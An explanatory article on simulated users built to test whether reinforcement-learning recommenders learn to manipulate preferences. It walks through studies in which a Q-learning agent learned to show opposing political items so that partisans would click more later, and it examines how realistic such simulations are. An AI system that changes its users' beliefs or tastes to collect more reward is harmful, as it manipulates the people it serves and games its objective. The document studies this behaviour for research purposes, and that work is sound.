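# Simulated environments for testing whether reinforcement learning agents learn to manipulate user preferences

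## The question and the parts of a simulation

A recommender is a system that chooses what to show a user, such as the next video, the order of a news feed or the products at the top of a shop's page. Designers usually reward it for engagement, meaning observable behaviour such as clicks or viewing time. Some now train it by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. But what people see affects what they later want and believe. To find out whether a recommender would learn to exploit this, researchers build populations of simulated users whose tastes or beliefs change with what they are shown. They train a recommender on these users and then examine how it has learned to treat them.

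The worry behind these simulations is that a recommender can raise its score by changing its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score rises if it predicts better, but also if its users become easier to predict, either because the unpredictable ones leave or because those who stay acquire new interests. The score doesn't show which of these happened. Similarly, a recommender rewarded per click may get more clicks because it has learned what a reader likes, or because it has changed her tastes to favor what it has plenty of.

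Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in its own future users or data. Such shifts are not bad in themselves. A collision warning system is meant to change its own future data, since drivers who heed the warning do not crash. The shift is a problem when the designers wanted better predictions but the system changed its users instead.

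### A news feed as a decision problem

Suppose a feed shows a reader one story at a time and has two kinds in stock, local news and outrage. She clicks on local news with probability 0.4, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on her first outrage story with probability only 0.2, but each outrage story that appears raises this probability by 0.1, up to a ceiling of 0.7. (The numbers are for illustration only.)

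The recommender is the agent here, and its action at each step is the choice of a story. A click brings a reward of 1 and anything else brings 0. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. Which policy is best depends on the horizon, the number of future steps whose reward the agent takes into account:

| Horizon (stories) | Expected clicks, local news only | Expected clicks, outrage only |
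|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 12.5 |

A myopic agent, trained to maximise only the current step's reward, shows this reader local news. An agent that counts rewards over six or more steps does better by showing her stories that she mostly ignores at first, because they lead her to click more later, which outweighs the early losses.

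The usual mathematical frame for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. In the feed, the state is the reader's current appetite for outrage, and the transition function is the rule that raises it. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the expected total reward over a horizon of H steps, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write as

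E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ].

Many systems have no fixed end point and instead use a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that γ sets how much a future reward is worth now. A click k steps away counts for γᵏ of a click today. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) sets γ to 0.999 in its simulation, so a click thirty steps away keeps about 97 per cent of its value.

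A longer horizon can sometimes be safer than a short one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also describe a feed in which clickbait gets more clicks immediately but leaves users disillusioned and less responsive afterwards. The myopic agent picks the clickbait, while the agent with the longer horizon avoids it.

### Once round the loop

The table relies on knowing the reader's click probabilities, which a real recommender does not know. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender cannot tell them apart, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. What each student clicks on depends on something that is not in the recommender's records, and a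 simulation has to supply it. One pass through a typical simulation runs as follows.

1. The program creates a user with a user state: the hidden beliefs, preferences and habits that determine how this user responds.
2. The agent consults its record of the session so far, and its policy picks an item or a slate, which is a short list of items.
3. A choice model turns the user state and the items on offer into a click, or into no click.
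4. The agent receives its reward.
5. The belief dynamics, the rule by which a simulated user's state changes after each item shown, produce a new user state.
6. The session continues from step 2 with the changed user. After each step, or after a batch of them, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards choices that led to more reward.

The agent can see the items, the clicks and the reward, but only the experimenter, who wrote them, can see the user state, the choice model and the belief dynamics. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of political news, the agent sees only six counts for each user: how many left-wing, centrist and right-wing items it has shown, and how many of each the user clicked on. It can't see the user's three click probabilities or the rule that changes them. To use that rule, the agent has to learn its effects from the counts.

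In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), the agents again received only past recommendations and clicks, yet they easily learned to shift the users' hidden features. One agent earned reward only for clicks on extreme content, and the other only for clicks on more neutral content. These rewards determined the direction of the shift, so the experiment tests what a bad actor could do on purpose. It does not test whether an agent rewarded for any click would learn such a strategy.

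The experimenter makes the simulated users changeable, but the agent sees only their clicks. An experiment can therefore show whether a given learning algorithm finds and uses this changeability from clicks alone, and how fast or how far. The change in users is not itself a finding, because the experimenter built in the possibility. Krueger and colleagues stress this about their own recommendation environment, where the shift happens "by construction".

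### Why researchers simulate

Platforms record what users do, but they have no record of what users truly wanted before and after a month on a feed, so estimates of preference change can't be checked against real data. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason for using simulated users, because its measures of unwanted change refer to internal preferences, for which real interactions never provide ground truth. In a simulation, the experimenter can read the user's internal state and compare it with the estimate.

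Their other reason is that logged data records only what users did under the policy running at the time. Mladenov and Hsu (2019), in *RecSim*, the announcement of a simulator from Google, discuss this problem with MovieLens 1M, a widely used collection of film ratings. It is hard to use such datasets to predict the long-term performance of a policy very different from the one that collected them, partly because many of the things that influenced users were not recorded.

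Statisticians can judge a new policy from an old log using off-policy evaluation. In its common form, importance weighting, each logged outcome gets a weight equal to the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's probability. If the new policy would take an action twice as often, its outcomes count double. But if the old policy never took the action, the log has no outcome to weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) calls this deficient support, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) says that existing methods can therefore judge only actions that the old policy explored enough.

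Manipulation makes the problem worse because it works through a sequence of actions. A feed that shows outrage at random one time in ten will show six outrage stories in a row, the shortest run that benefits the agent in the example above, in one out of every million stretches of six. An analyst estimating the effect of an all-outrage policy over six steps would have to base the whole estimate on those rare stretches, each with a weight of a million. If the platform's policy involves no randomness, there might be no such stretches to use.

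If researchers hypothesize that an untried policy manipulates people, testing it on real users means deliberately trying to manipulate them. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that experiments with actual users would raise ethical questions, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues mention the cost and the risk of harm in collecting data with unsafe policies. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also observe that outsiders have difficulty studying a deployed recommender without its owners' permission, which owners rarely give for research that might embarrass them.

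Researchers who are not studying manipulation also use simulation, simply to save money. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) trains and tests its recommenders in a simulator called KuaiSim, on the grounds that evaluation on live users can be prohibitively expensive. The reward is clicks, and each session has at most twenty interactions.

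### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a recommender "manipulates" its users may mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that it changes them, that it has an incentive to change them, or that it has learned to change them because doing so increases its reward.

The weakest claim is that a recommender changes its users, and hardly anyone would deny it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that any policy has some influence on preferences. Even a feed that picked stories at random would have some. Preference shift is the neutral term for any change in a user's preferences over time, whatever its cause and whether it is good or bad. Working out how much of a shift the recommender caused requires a comparison. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare how preferences develop under a policy with how they would have developed under a policy that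 does nothing, and say that the first policy has influence if the two differ.

An incentive is a property of the set-up, and it can exist before any training. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour exists to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which there is an incentive to influence users only if every optimal policy influences them. By that definition, the outrage feed has an incentive at a horizon of six but not at a horizon of five, where plain local news does equally well.

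Whether an agent has learned to act on the incentive depends on the policy that training produces. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish the incentive from the learned behavior in their account of user tampering, which is changing a user's preferences to get more reward later. Tampering is "learnable" if the incentive exists and the agent can act on it. A recommender "exploits" tampering if its policy differs anywhere from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

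An agent can easily miss an incentive that is present. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence to a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) as possible reasons. The outrage feed has such a local optimum. Compared with showing only local news, showing one outrage story loses 0.2 expected clicks. The total loss is 0.3 after two or three outrage stories and 0.2 after four. The agent breaks even at the fifth and gains clicks overall only at the sixth, so an agent that stops after two or three will have seen only losses.

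The opposite error is to infer a learned strategy from a change in users. For example, a feed might carry a lot of outrage because outrage is easy to produce. If its readers develop a taste for outrage and click more, the operator earns more. There is then an incentive to change users in this way, but no algorithm has learned to do it. An observer with only the platform's records would have a hard time telling this feed from one whose algorithm had learned to change its users.

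"Manipulation" implies more than any of these terms. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that existing notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. The simulations provide evidence about incentives and, less directly, about intent, but further argument is needed to show whether users notice the influence or are worse off for it.

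### Where the question came from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the argument to a wide readership in 2019, in his book *Human Compatible* and in a *Wired* article with Groth and Nitzberg. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that algorithms that maximise clickthrough "will, in pursuit of their long-term objective, learn to manipulate humans" so that people's clicks become more predictable, and that this may be contributing to polarisation. *Human Compatible* gives a mechanism: people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.

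Before Russell, *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) described the curation of a social network as a reinforcement learning problem in which the algorithm has a partial estimate of each user's mental state. The paper compared the subtler strategies available to such an algorithm to a bar owner giving away heavily salted snacks.

In terms of the three claims, Russell's sentence moves from an incentive to a learned strategy without evidence that one leads to the other. The incentive exists under his assumptions. But changing what people want may be hard, and the gain from doing so may be small compared with the noise in their behaviour and the gain from serving the tastes they already have. Reasoning from the objective alone cannot establish how hard the change is or how large the gain would be.

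Google released RecSim in 2019 for general research on reinforcement learning in recommenders, not to study manipulation. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RecSim*, present it as a kit that lets researchers vary their assumptions about users' preferences, hidden states and their changes, and how users choose. Mladenov and Hsu say that high-fidelity simulation of all user behaviour is not an explicit goal. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) announced a successor meant to address the gap between simulation and real applications.

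The argument and the toolkit are no longer new, and researchers have since applied the same loop to other agents. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) replaces the recommender with a chatbot and clicks with simulated user feedback. But the division into parts has lasted. RecSim has a user model, a choice model and a transition model for what happens to a user after an item, and it leaves the contents of the transition model to whoever runs the experiment.

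## How simulated users change their minds

Experimenters have modeled belief dynamics in very different ways. In some simulations, users grow fond of whatever they see often. In others, a story from the opposing side strengthens the views they already hold. The choice of rule matters because an agent can exploit only the changes the rule allows, and the result is relevant to real platforms only if real people change in a similar way.

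### Content from the other side

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe each user by three click probabilities: θL for left-wing items, θC for centrist items and θR for right-wing items. A user counts as left-wing if θL is the largest of the three at the start. Whenever the recommender shows such a user a right-wing item, the program applies

θL ← min(p · θL, cap),

where p, the "polarisation factor", is a random number with a mean above 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way. In the experiments the cap is 0.75, an arbitrary limit that stops users from clicking on everything their own side produces.

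Suppose p is always 1.1, although the paper requires only that its mean exceed 1. The "strong left" user in the simulation starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. One right-wing item raises her θL from 0.4 to 0.44, and seven take it to the cap. Opening a thirty-item session with a right-wing item lowers the expected clicks on that first item by 0.3, because she clicks on it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. But it also adds 0.04 to the probability of a click on each of the 29 left-wing items that can follow, which adds 1.16 expected clicks in all. The rule never lowers a probability, so the agent keeps whatever it gains. Centrist users don't react to any item, so the agent can't exploit them in this way.

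In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Matthew Sparr keeps the backfire but confines it to distant content. Each user has a single belief u between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and each item has a position c on the same line. If d = c − u is the distance from the user to the item, belief moves in proportion to d(1 − d²). For a user at −0.7, this gives the following:

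| Item's position | d | d(1 − d²) | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.384 | towards the item |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.288 | towards the item |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | none |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | −1.344 | away from the item |

The push at a distance of 1.4 is almost five times as strong as the one at 0.8 and acts in the opposite direction. Sparr then scales each push by the user's malleability and by her engagement with the platform. Engagement starts at zero and rises with each click, so a newcomer's beliefs do not move until she has clicked on something. A third factor, 1 − u², slows any move towards the user's own extreme. For the user at −0.7, this factor is 0.51, which reduces the push of −1.344 to −0.685.

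An agent can lead one of these users along the line with items slightly ahead of her, or push her with items far behind her. Pushing doesn't work on a user at the exact centre, since no item lies more than 1 away from her.

Sparr takes the attraction from the Bounded Confidence Model, a standard model of opinion dynamics in which two people move towards each other if their opinions differ by less than some threshold. The attraction therefore rests on modelling convention rather than measurement, and no data establish where it turns into repulsion. He bases the repulsion mainly on the same field experiment that Kasirzadeh and Evans use.

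### Does opposing content backfire?

The experiment took place on Twitter in late 2017. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Participants did not know this when they accepted. Before and after the month, they answered the same ten policy questions, and their answers placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

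The Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. This average includes the 43 per cent who turned the offer down. For the 53 Republicans who could answer every weekly question about the tweets, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation goes well beyond what Bail and colleagues found. It treats the two sides alike, though only the Republicans moved measurably, and it changes clicks, though Bail and colleagues measured opinions. It also works much faster. A month of the real treatment, about 700 messages, moved Republicans by between 0.12 and 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, while seven items nearly double a simulated user's click probability when p is 1.1. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they greatly simplified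 polarisation because they wanted an environment in which tampering was possible rather than a faithful model of voters.

Bail and colleagues also could not determine what the Republicans were reacting to. They could not rule out that seeing more political content of any kind caused the effect, or that participants reacted to the women and members of ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal account shared. They suggest that hostility to elites may have strengthened the effect, since the messages came from prominent people and organisations.

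Several later experiments looked for a similar effect and did not find it. Sparr cites one by Levy (2021), who encouraged Facebook users to "like" news outlets from the other side and found that their affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) fell. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this kind of result with the Twitter experiment and notes that the Facebook treatment used news outlets. Perhaps people tolerate the other side's news outlets better than its politicians. Sparr instead suggests that affective polarisation may fall while ideological polarisation (the distance between people's positions on issues) rises.

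Two larger tests make Sparr's explanation harder to accept as a general one. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 election in which researchers cut the content that 23,377 American users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, so they saw more from the other side. If every such item pushed them away, these users should have become more extreme, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (2025), Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues exposed people in Türkiye to online media from across the political divide for seven months and found evidence of ideological moderation, the opposite of backfire. In another experiment, researchers paid American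 liberals to read sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to read sites such as Mother Jones, and found little sign of backfire.

Backfire may happen to some people in some settings, but the evidence does not support a rule that applies it to every partisan at every exposure. A simulation with such a rule can show what an agent does when backfire is reliable, but not that a real recommender could rely on it.

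### Liking what is familiar

In the recommendation environment that Krueger and colleagues built, showing users an article never makes them less interested in that type of article. The environment has ten types of user and ten types of article, and a table W records how interested each user type is in each article type. When the recommender shows a user of type x an article of type y, the program adds 0.003 to W(x, y), even if the user clicks on something else. It then rescales the interests of type x so that their squares add up to 1, which shrinks interest in the other article types. For example, if there were only two article types, with interests of 0.6 and 0.8, showing the first would raise 0.6 to 0.603, and rescaling would leave about 0.602 and 0.799.

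A second update determines which user types come back. Each type has a loyalty score g, and its chance of supplying the next visitor is proportional to e^g. The program adds 0.03 × W(x, y) to g. Here the increase is 0.018, which raises the odds of seeing this type again by about 1.8 per cent. Types that like what they see gradually come to supply most of the visitors. Together, the two updates allow both of the shifts that Krueger and colleagues warn of. An agent can narrow a user type's interests by repeating a topic, or it can please the predictable types until they largely replace the others.

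As evidence from humans, Krueger and colleagues cite the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more if one has encountered it before. They report research by Pennycook and colleagues in which a single exposure to a fake news story made people more likely to believe it, and repetition added to the effect. Exposure did not increase belief in absurd claims, such as that the world is a perfect cube. These findings concern belief, but the simulation assumes that exposure makes people more interested in stories of the same kind. The paper connects the two only with the word "presumably".

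Research on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar, comes closer to what the simulation needs. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write it as

π ← π + γ(v − π).

Here π is a list of numbers describing the user's tastes, v describes the item in the same terms, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, the value used in several simulations, each item moves the user's tastes a tenth of the way toward the item. A user who scores 0 on sport moves to 0.1 after seeing an item that scores 1, and to 0.19 after a second such item.

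In one cited experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with particular proportions. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. If the same holds for feeds, γ is not a constant, and an item that stands out as strange may hardly change a user's preferences.

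Curmei and colleagues also designed a recommender by hand, rather than training one, to exploit such users. It offers only items that lie in the direction in which the user's estimated tastes have just moved, which keeps her tastes circling. It did better on both ratings and variety than a recommender that makes the best possible trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed. Platforms often use ratings and variety as signs that a system is serving people well, but here both improved because the recommender kept changing users' tastes.

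Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make the effect of an item depend on whether the user already likes it. The user's preferences p and the item q are vectors of length 1, and their inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much she likes the item. After each item the preferences become

p + η(p·q)q,

which the model then rescales to length 1. The user moves towards an item she likes, away from one she dislikes, and not at all if she is indifferent. With η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.5, one showing raises the affinity to 0.536. Because the update is linear in p apart from the rescaling, Dean and Morgenstern can solve for the whole path. After ten showings of the same item the affinity is 0.83, and after twenty it is 0.97. Had she started at −0.5, she would have come to dislike the item just as quickly.

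An agent hardly needs reinforcement learning to exploit this, because it can pick any item the user mildly likes and show it repeatedly until her preferences move close to it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore treat high ratings as an almost trivial goal, and spend the rest of the paper on how a recommender could leave people's preferences roughly where they were.

Their rule is based on biased assimilation, in which people accept what fits their views and react against what does not. They cite polarisation and online radicalisation as support, but they also mention evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and their rule cannot produce boredom. Real users would probably not come to love an item after seeing it twenty times.

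### Expectation and boredom

In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, users adapt to the feed they expect. Tastes and items are directions on a circle, and the engagement an item brings is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste. After each feed, the user guesses what later feeds will contain by cubing the share of each kind of item and rescaling. A feed that is 60 per cent one kind and 40 per cent another leads her to expect 77 and 23 per cent. She then picks her next taste at random, with a higher probability for tastes that have a higher value

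V = 0.9 × (expected engagement, judged by her present taste) + 0.1 × (expected engagement, judged by the new taste).

Suppose a user expects only items 60 degrees away from her present taste. Each has a cosine of 0.5 with that taste, so keeping her taste has a value of 0.5. Adopting a taste that matches the items exactly has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The difference is small, but it recurs at every step. An agent can therefore change a user's taste over time by filling the feed with one kind of content.

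Carroll, Dragan and colleagues adapted this model from a theory of "chosen preferences" that the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. The theory explains, for example, why people come to dislike what they cannot have. Curmei and colleagues object that the simulation paper never discusses whether this matters for recommenders. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that results from the model would carry over to real users. The objection applies more to the realism of their simulated users than to their method, which is meant to learn from data how preferences change.

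Curmei and colleagues model two other effects that involve expectations. One is operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has rewarded them. Their simulated user compares her rating of an item with a weighted average of her past ratings. If the item is better than she expected, her tastes move towards it, and if it is worse, they move towards its opposite. For example, if she expects a rating of 0.5 and gives 0.8, the surprise is arctan(0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.29, and with γ = 0.1 she moves 2.9 per cent of the way to the item. The formula as printed subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts the paper's description. In principle an agent could exploit this effect by showing dull items first to lower her expectations.

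But under this rule, when a recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's enthusiasm builds until her expectations catch up with it. A slightly disappointing item then makes her lose interest in everything for a while. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and accept that the formula may be at fault. Most of the evidence for operant conditioning comes from animals and concerns behaviour, so using it as a rule for preferences requires a further assumption.

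The other effect, hedonic adaptation, counteracts the agent's influence. People's enjoyment drifts back to a baseline whatever they see, modelled as π ← π + γ(b − π), where b is the baseline taste. With γ = 0.01, half of any induced change disappears in about 69 steps. An agent can still keep a user away from her baseline, but only by continuing to influence her. If mere exposure also acts, with γ = 0.1, and the agent always shows the same item, the user's taste settles about 91 per cent of the way from her baseline to that item.

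The experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite for adaptation used songs and paintings, the sort of content that recommenders handle. Listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and viewers' happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three fifteen-second exposures. These effects are large, but the exposures are so short that they are weak evidence about tastes that build up over months. The effects also run in the opposite direction to mere exposure, so anyone who designs a simulation with only one of the two has assumed in advance whether repetition makes users like something more or less.

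### From tastes to clicks

A change in taste earns an agent nothing until the choice model turns it into engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use the conditional logit model. If a user with taste u sees a slate of items, the probability that she picks item x is

P(x) = e^(β x·u) / Σ e^(β x′·u),

where the sum runs over all items x′ on the slate and β sets how closely her choices follow her taste. At β = 0 she picks at random. Now give her two items, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. At β = 1 she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 4 she picks it 98 per cent of the time.

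In the simulation, β depends on where the user's taste lies on the circle. It has one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees, and users start at around 130 degrees. Users at 270 degrees produce more engagement than users at 80 degrees because they choose more consistently, not because they enjoy their favourite items more. The reward for shifting users' tastes therefore comes from the choice model, while the belief rule only makes the shift possible. If β were the same everywhere, no taste would produce much more engagement than another, and an agent would have little reason to manipulate users, even with the same belief dynamics.

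The two political simulations also differ in how much an agent gains by moving users. Sparr makes the probability of a click depend on the distance between user and item, and his recommender always has items from all seven bands of the political spectrum. It can closely match users anywhere on the spectrum, so an agent rewarded for any click gains little by moving them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, partisans who have moved are more likely to click on their own side's content, with a probability of up to 0.75 instead of 0.4. Both simulations include backfire, but only in theirs does it substantially increase the agent's reward.

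The choice model also affects how well clicks reflect a user's tastes. In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, an item's share of the feed multiplies its chance of selection. Suppose that 80 per cent of a feed is worth 0 to a user and 20 per cent is worth 1. With β = 1, she still picks an item worth 0 about 60 per cent of the time, and someone who saw only her clicks might conclude that she preferred such items. The simulation also forces her to pick something from every slate, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call unrealistic, and they suggest adding a "choose nothing" option.

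### Users who leave

People can also close the app, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users stay for all thirty items, however many they ignore. An agent can therefore show a user content she dislikes for part of the session without any risk of losing her.

For the strong-left user, with p at 1.1, showing one right-wing item first and only left-wing items afterwards yields 12.86 expected clicks, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing items. If the right-wing item had more than about a 7 per cent chance of driving her away for good, the agent would do better to leave it out.

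Sparr does let users leave. Each user has a satisfaction score that starts at 1. Each ignored item divides it by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, and each click raises it by a similar factor, up to a maximum of 1. Once satisfaction falls below a threshold, the probability of leaving is 1 − satisfaction/threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a typical user would reach it after 13 ignored items in a row, and after 17 she would have about a 20 per cent chance of leaving at that step. When Sparr showed items at random to 1,000 users, they began to leave after about 30 items, and all had left by about 80. The agent loses a point for each departure, as well as the clicks it would have collected later. It can still manipulate users, but it has to keep them clicking.

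In Krueger and colleagues' environment, the agent can benefit from users leaving if those who leave are the hard-to-predict ones. They report that their results hold as long as loyalty changes faster than interests. In their main runs, the rate for loyalty is ten times the rate for interests.

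## Two political simulations with different results

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained recommenders on simulated readers of political news, and so did Matthew Sparr. In both simulations, seeing the other side's content can harden a partisan's views. Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent learned to polarise its users, which made them click more later. One of Sparr's agents was also rewarded for clicks of any kind, but it did not push users towards extreme views. Most of the difference comes from how each simulation determines a user's clicks from their political views.

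### An agent that learned to polarise

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the agent recommends a left-wing, centrist or right-wing item at each of 30 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The program picks the user for each session at random from a population of five, who start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
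| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans drew the polarisation factor p uniformly from between 1.01 and 1.10. Showing a partisan one item from the opposing side therefore raises her probability of clicking on her own side's items by 5.5 per cent on average, with the probability capped at 0.75.

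The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and each entry (a Q-value) estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken a little way towards

reward + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state),

where the discount rate γ is 0.999. The state consists of the six counts of items shown and clicked, which can take about 1.9 million different combinations in 30 steps.

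Industrial systems have too many states for a table, so they use a neural network to estimate the Q-values. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because this form of Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, whereas a network might have settled on a good but suboptimal policy that did not manipulate users' preferences. The guarantee is weaker here because the proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant about the past, and this state consists of counts, which leave out the order of events. For example, three clicks on left-wing items mean something different before a run of right-wing items than after it.

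After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the policy for 10,000 sessions with each user. With the two left-wing users, the policy tried out centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users click on only one time in ten. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the same with right-wing users, but with the sides reversed.

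The evidence for tampering comes from the second quarter. By then the agent can infer fairly well which side the user is on, and right-wing items bring very little direct reward, so their main value is their effect on her later clicks. The centrist user is a partial control, because nothing the agent shows her changes her click probabilities. With her, the agent had no such phase and recommended the three sources roughly in proportion to her initial preferences. A stricter control would be to train the same agent with p fixed at 1, so that opposing items had no effect on any user.

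The policy also tampered with four users who were not in its training population. Two were more extreme than anyone in that population, and the other two were "anti-centrists", who click more readily on items from either wing than on centrist ones. This is not very surprising, because the table has entries for counts rather than for people, and an extreme left-wing user produces much the same counts as a strong-left user sometimes does by chance. All four also follow the same polarisation rule as the partisans in the training population. The test therefore shows that the policy does not depend on five particular starting points, but it gives little evidence about users who change in some other way.

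Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their agent with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They think this adds to the concern, because the agent learned to tamper every time they retrained it, even though policies that mostly avoided tampering would have earned about as much. But the result also suggests that tampering gained the agent little reward.

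### When an opposing item pays

Suppose the agent already knows the user's preferences. Let θ be her click probability for items from her own side, rθ her click probability for opposing items, and h the number of steps left. Ignore the cap and the discount rate for the moment. If the agent shows only her own side's items, it can expect hθ clicks. If it shows one opposing item first, it can expect rθ clicks from that item and pθ from each of the h − 1 items that follow. The opposing item is worthwhile if

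rθ + (h − 1)pθ > hθ,

which is the same as

p > (h − r)/(h − 1).

For the strong-left user, r is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which gives these thresholds:

| Steps left (h) | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.083 |
| 30 | 1.026 |
| 100 | 1.008 |

The 30-step threshold is still 1.026 when the discount rate of 0.999 is included. The average p in the experiment, 1.055, is above this threshold but below the one for ten steps. At that average, polarising the strong-left user is worthwhile only if at least 15 steps remain, so in ten-item sessions the same agent would normally have no incentive to tamper with the same users.

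A longer run of opposing items cannot rescue a plan whose first item does not pay. After k opposing items, one more changes the expected total by

θ × ( r − pᵏ [1 − (h − k − 1)(p − 1)] ).

If this is negative at k = 0, it is also negative for every larger k, because both pᵏ and the bracket grow with k. The threshold for one item is therefore the threshold for tampering of any length.

Above the threshold, the gain depends heavily on p. If p is always 1.1, the top of the range, seven right-wing items raise the strong-left user's click probability from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The agent can then expect 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks, 50 per cent more than the 12 it would expect if it never tampered. If p is always 1.055, the best plan uses eleven right-wing items, which raise her probability to about 0.72, and yields about 14.8 clicks, a gain of 23 per cent.

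Even this overstates what the trained agent could gain, because it first has to learn which side the user is on. Suppose that takes eight steps, leaving 22. With p at 1.055, the best plan is to show seven opposing items and then fifteen from the user's own side, which roughly matches the length of the second phase in the experiment. This plan yields 9.43 expected clicks over the 22 steps, compared with 8.80 for showing only items from the user's own side. The agent would spend about a quarter of the session on opposing items to gain about 0.6 clicks.

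The baseline also polarises users, but by accident. During its ten random steps, it shows a partisan user an average of 3.3 items from the opposing side, which raises her probability of clicking on items from her own side by about a fifth (from 0.4 to 0.48 for the strong-left user). This increases the baseline's reward over the 20 steps that follow. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention that such a policy may make a handful of polarising recommendations by chance, but the effect on its reward is not negligible.

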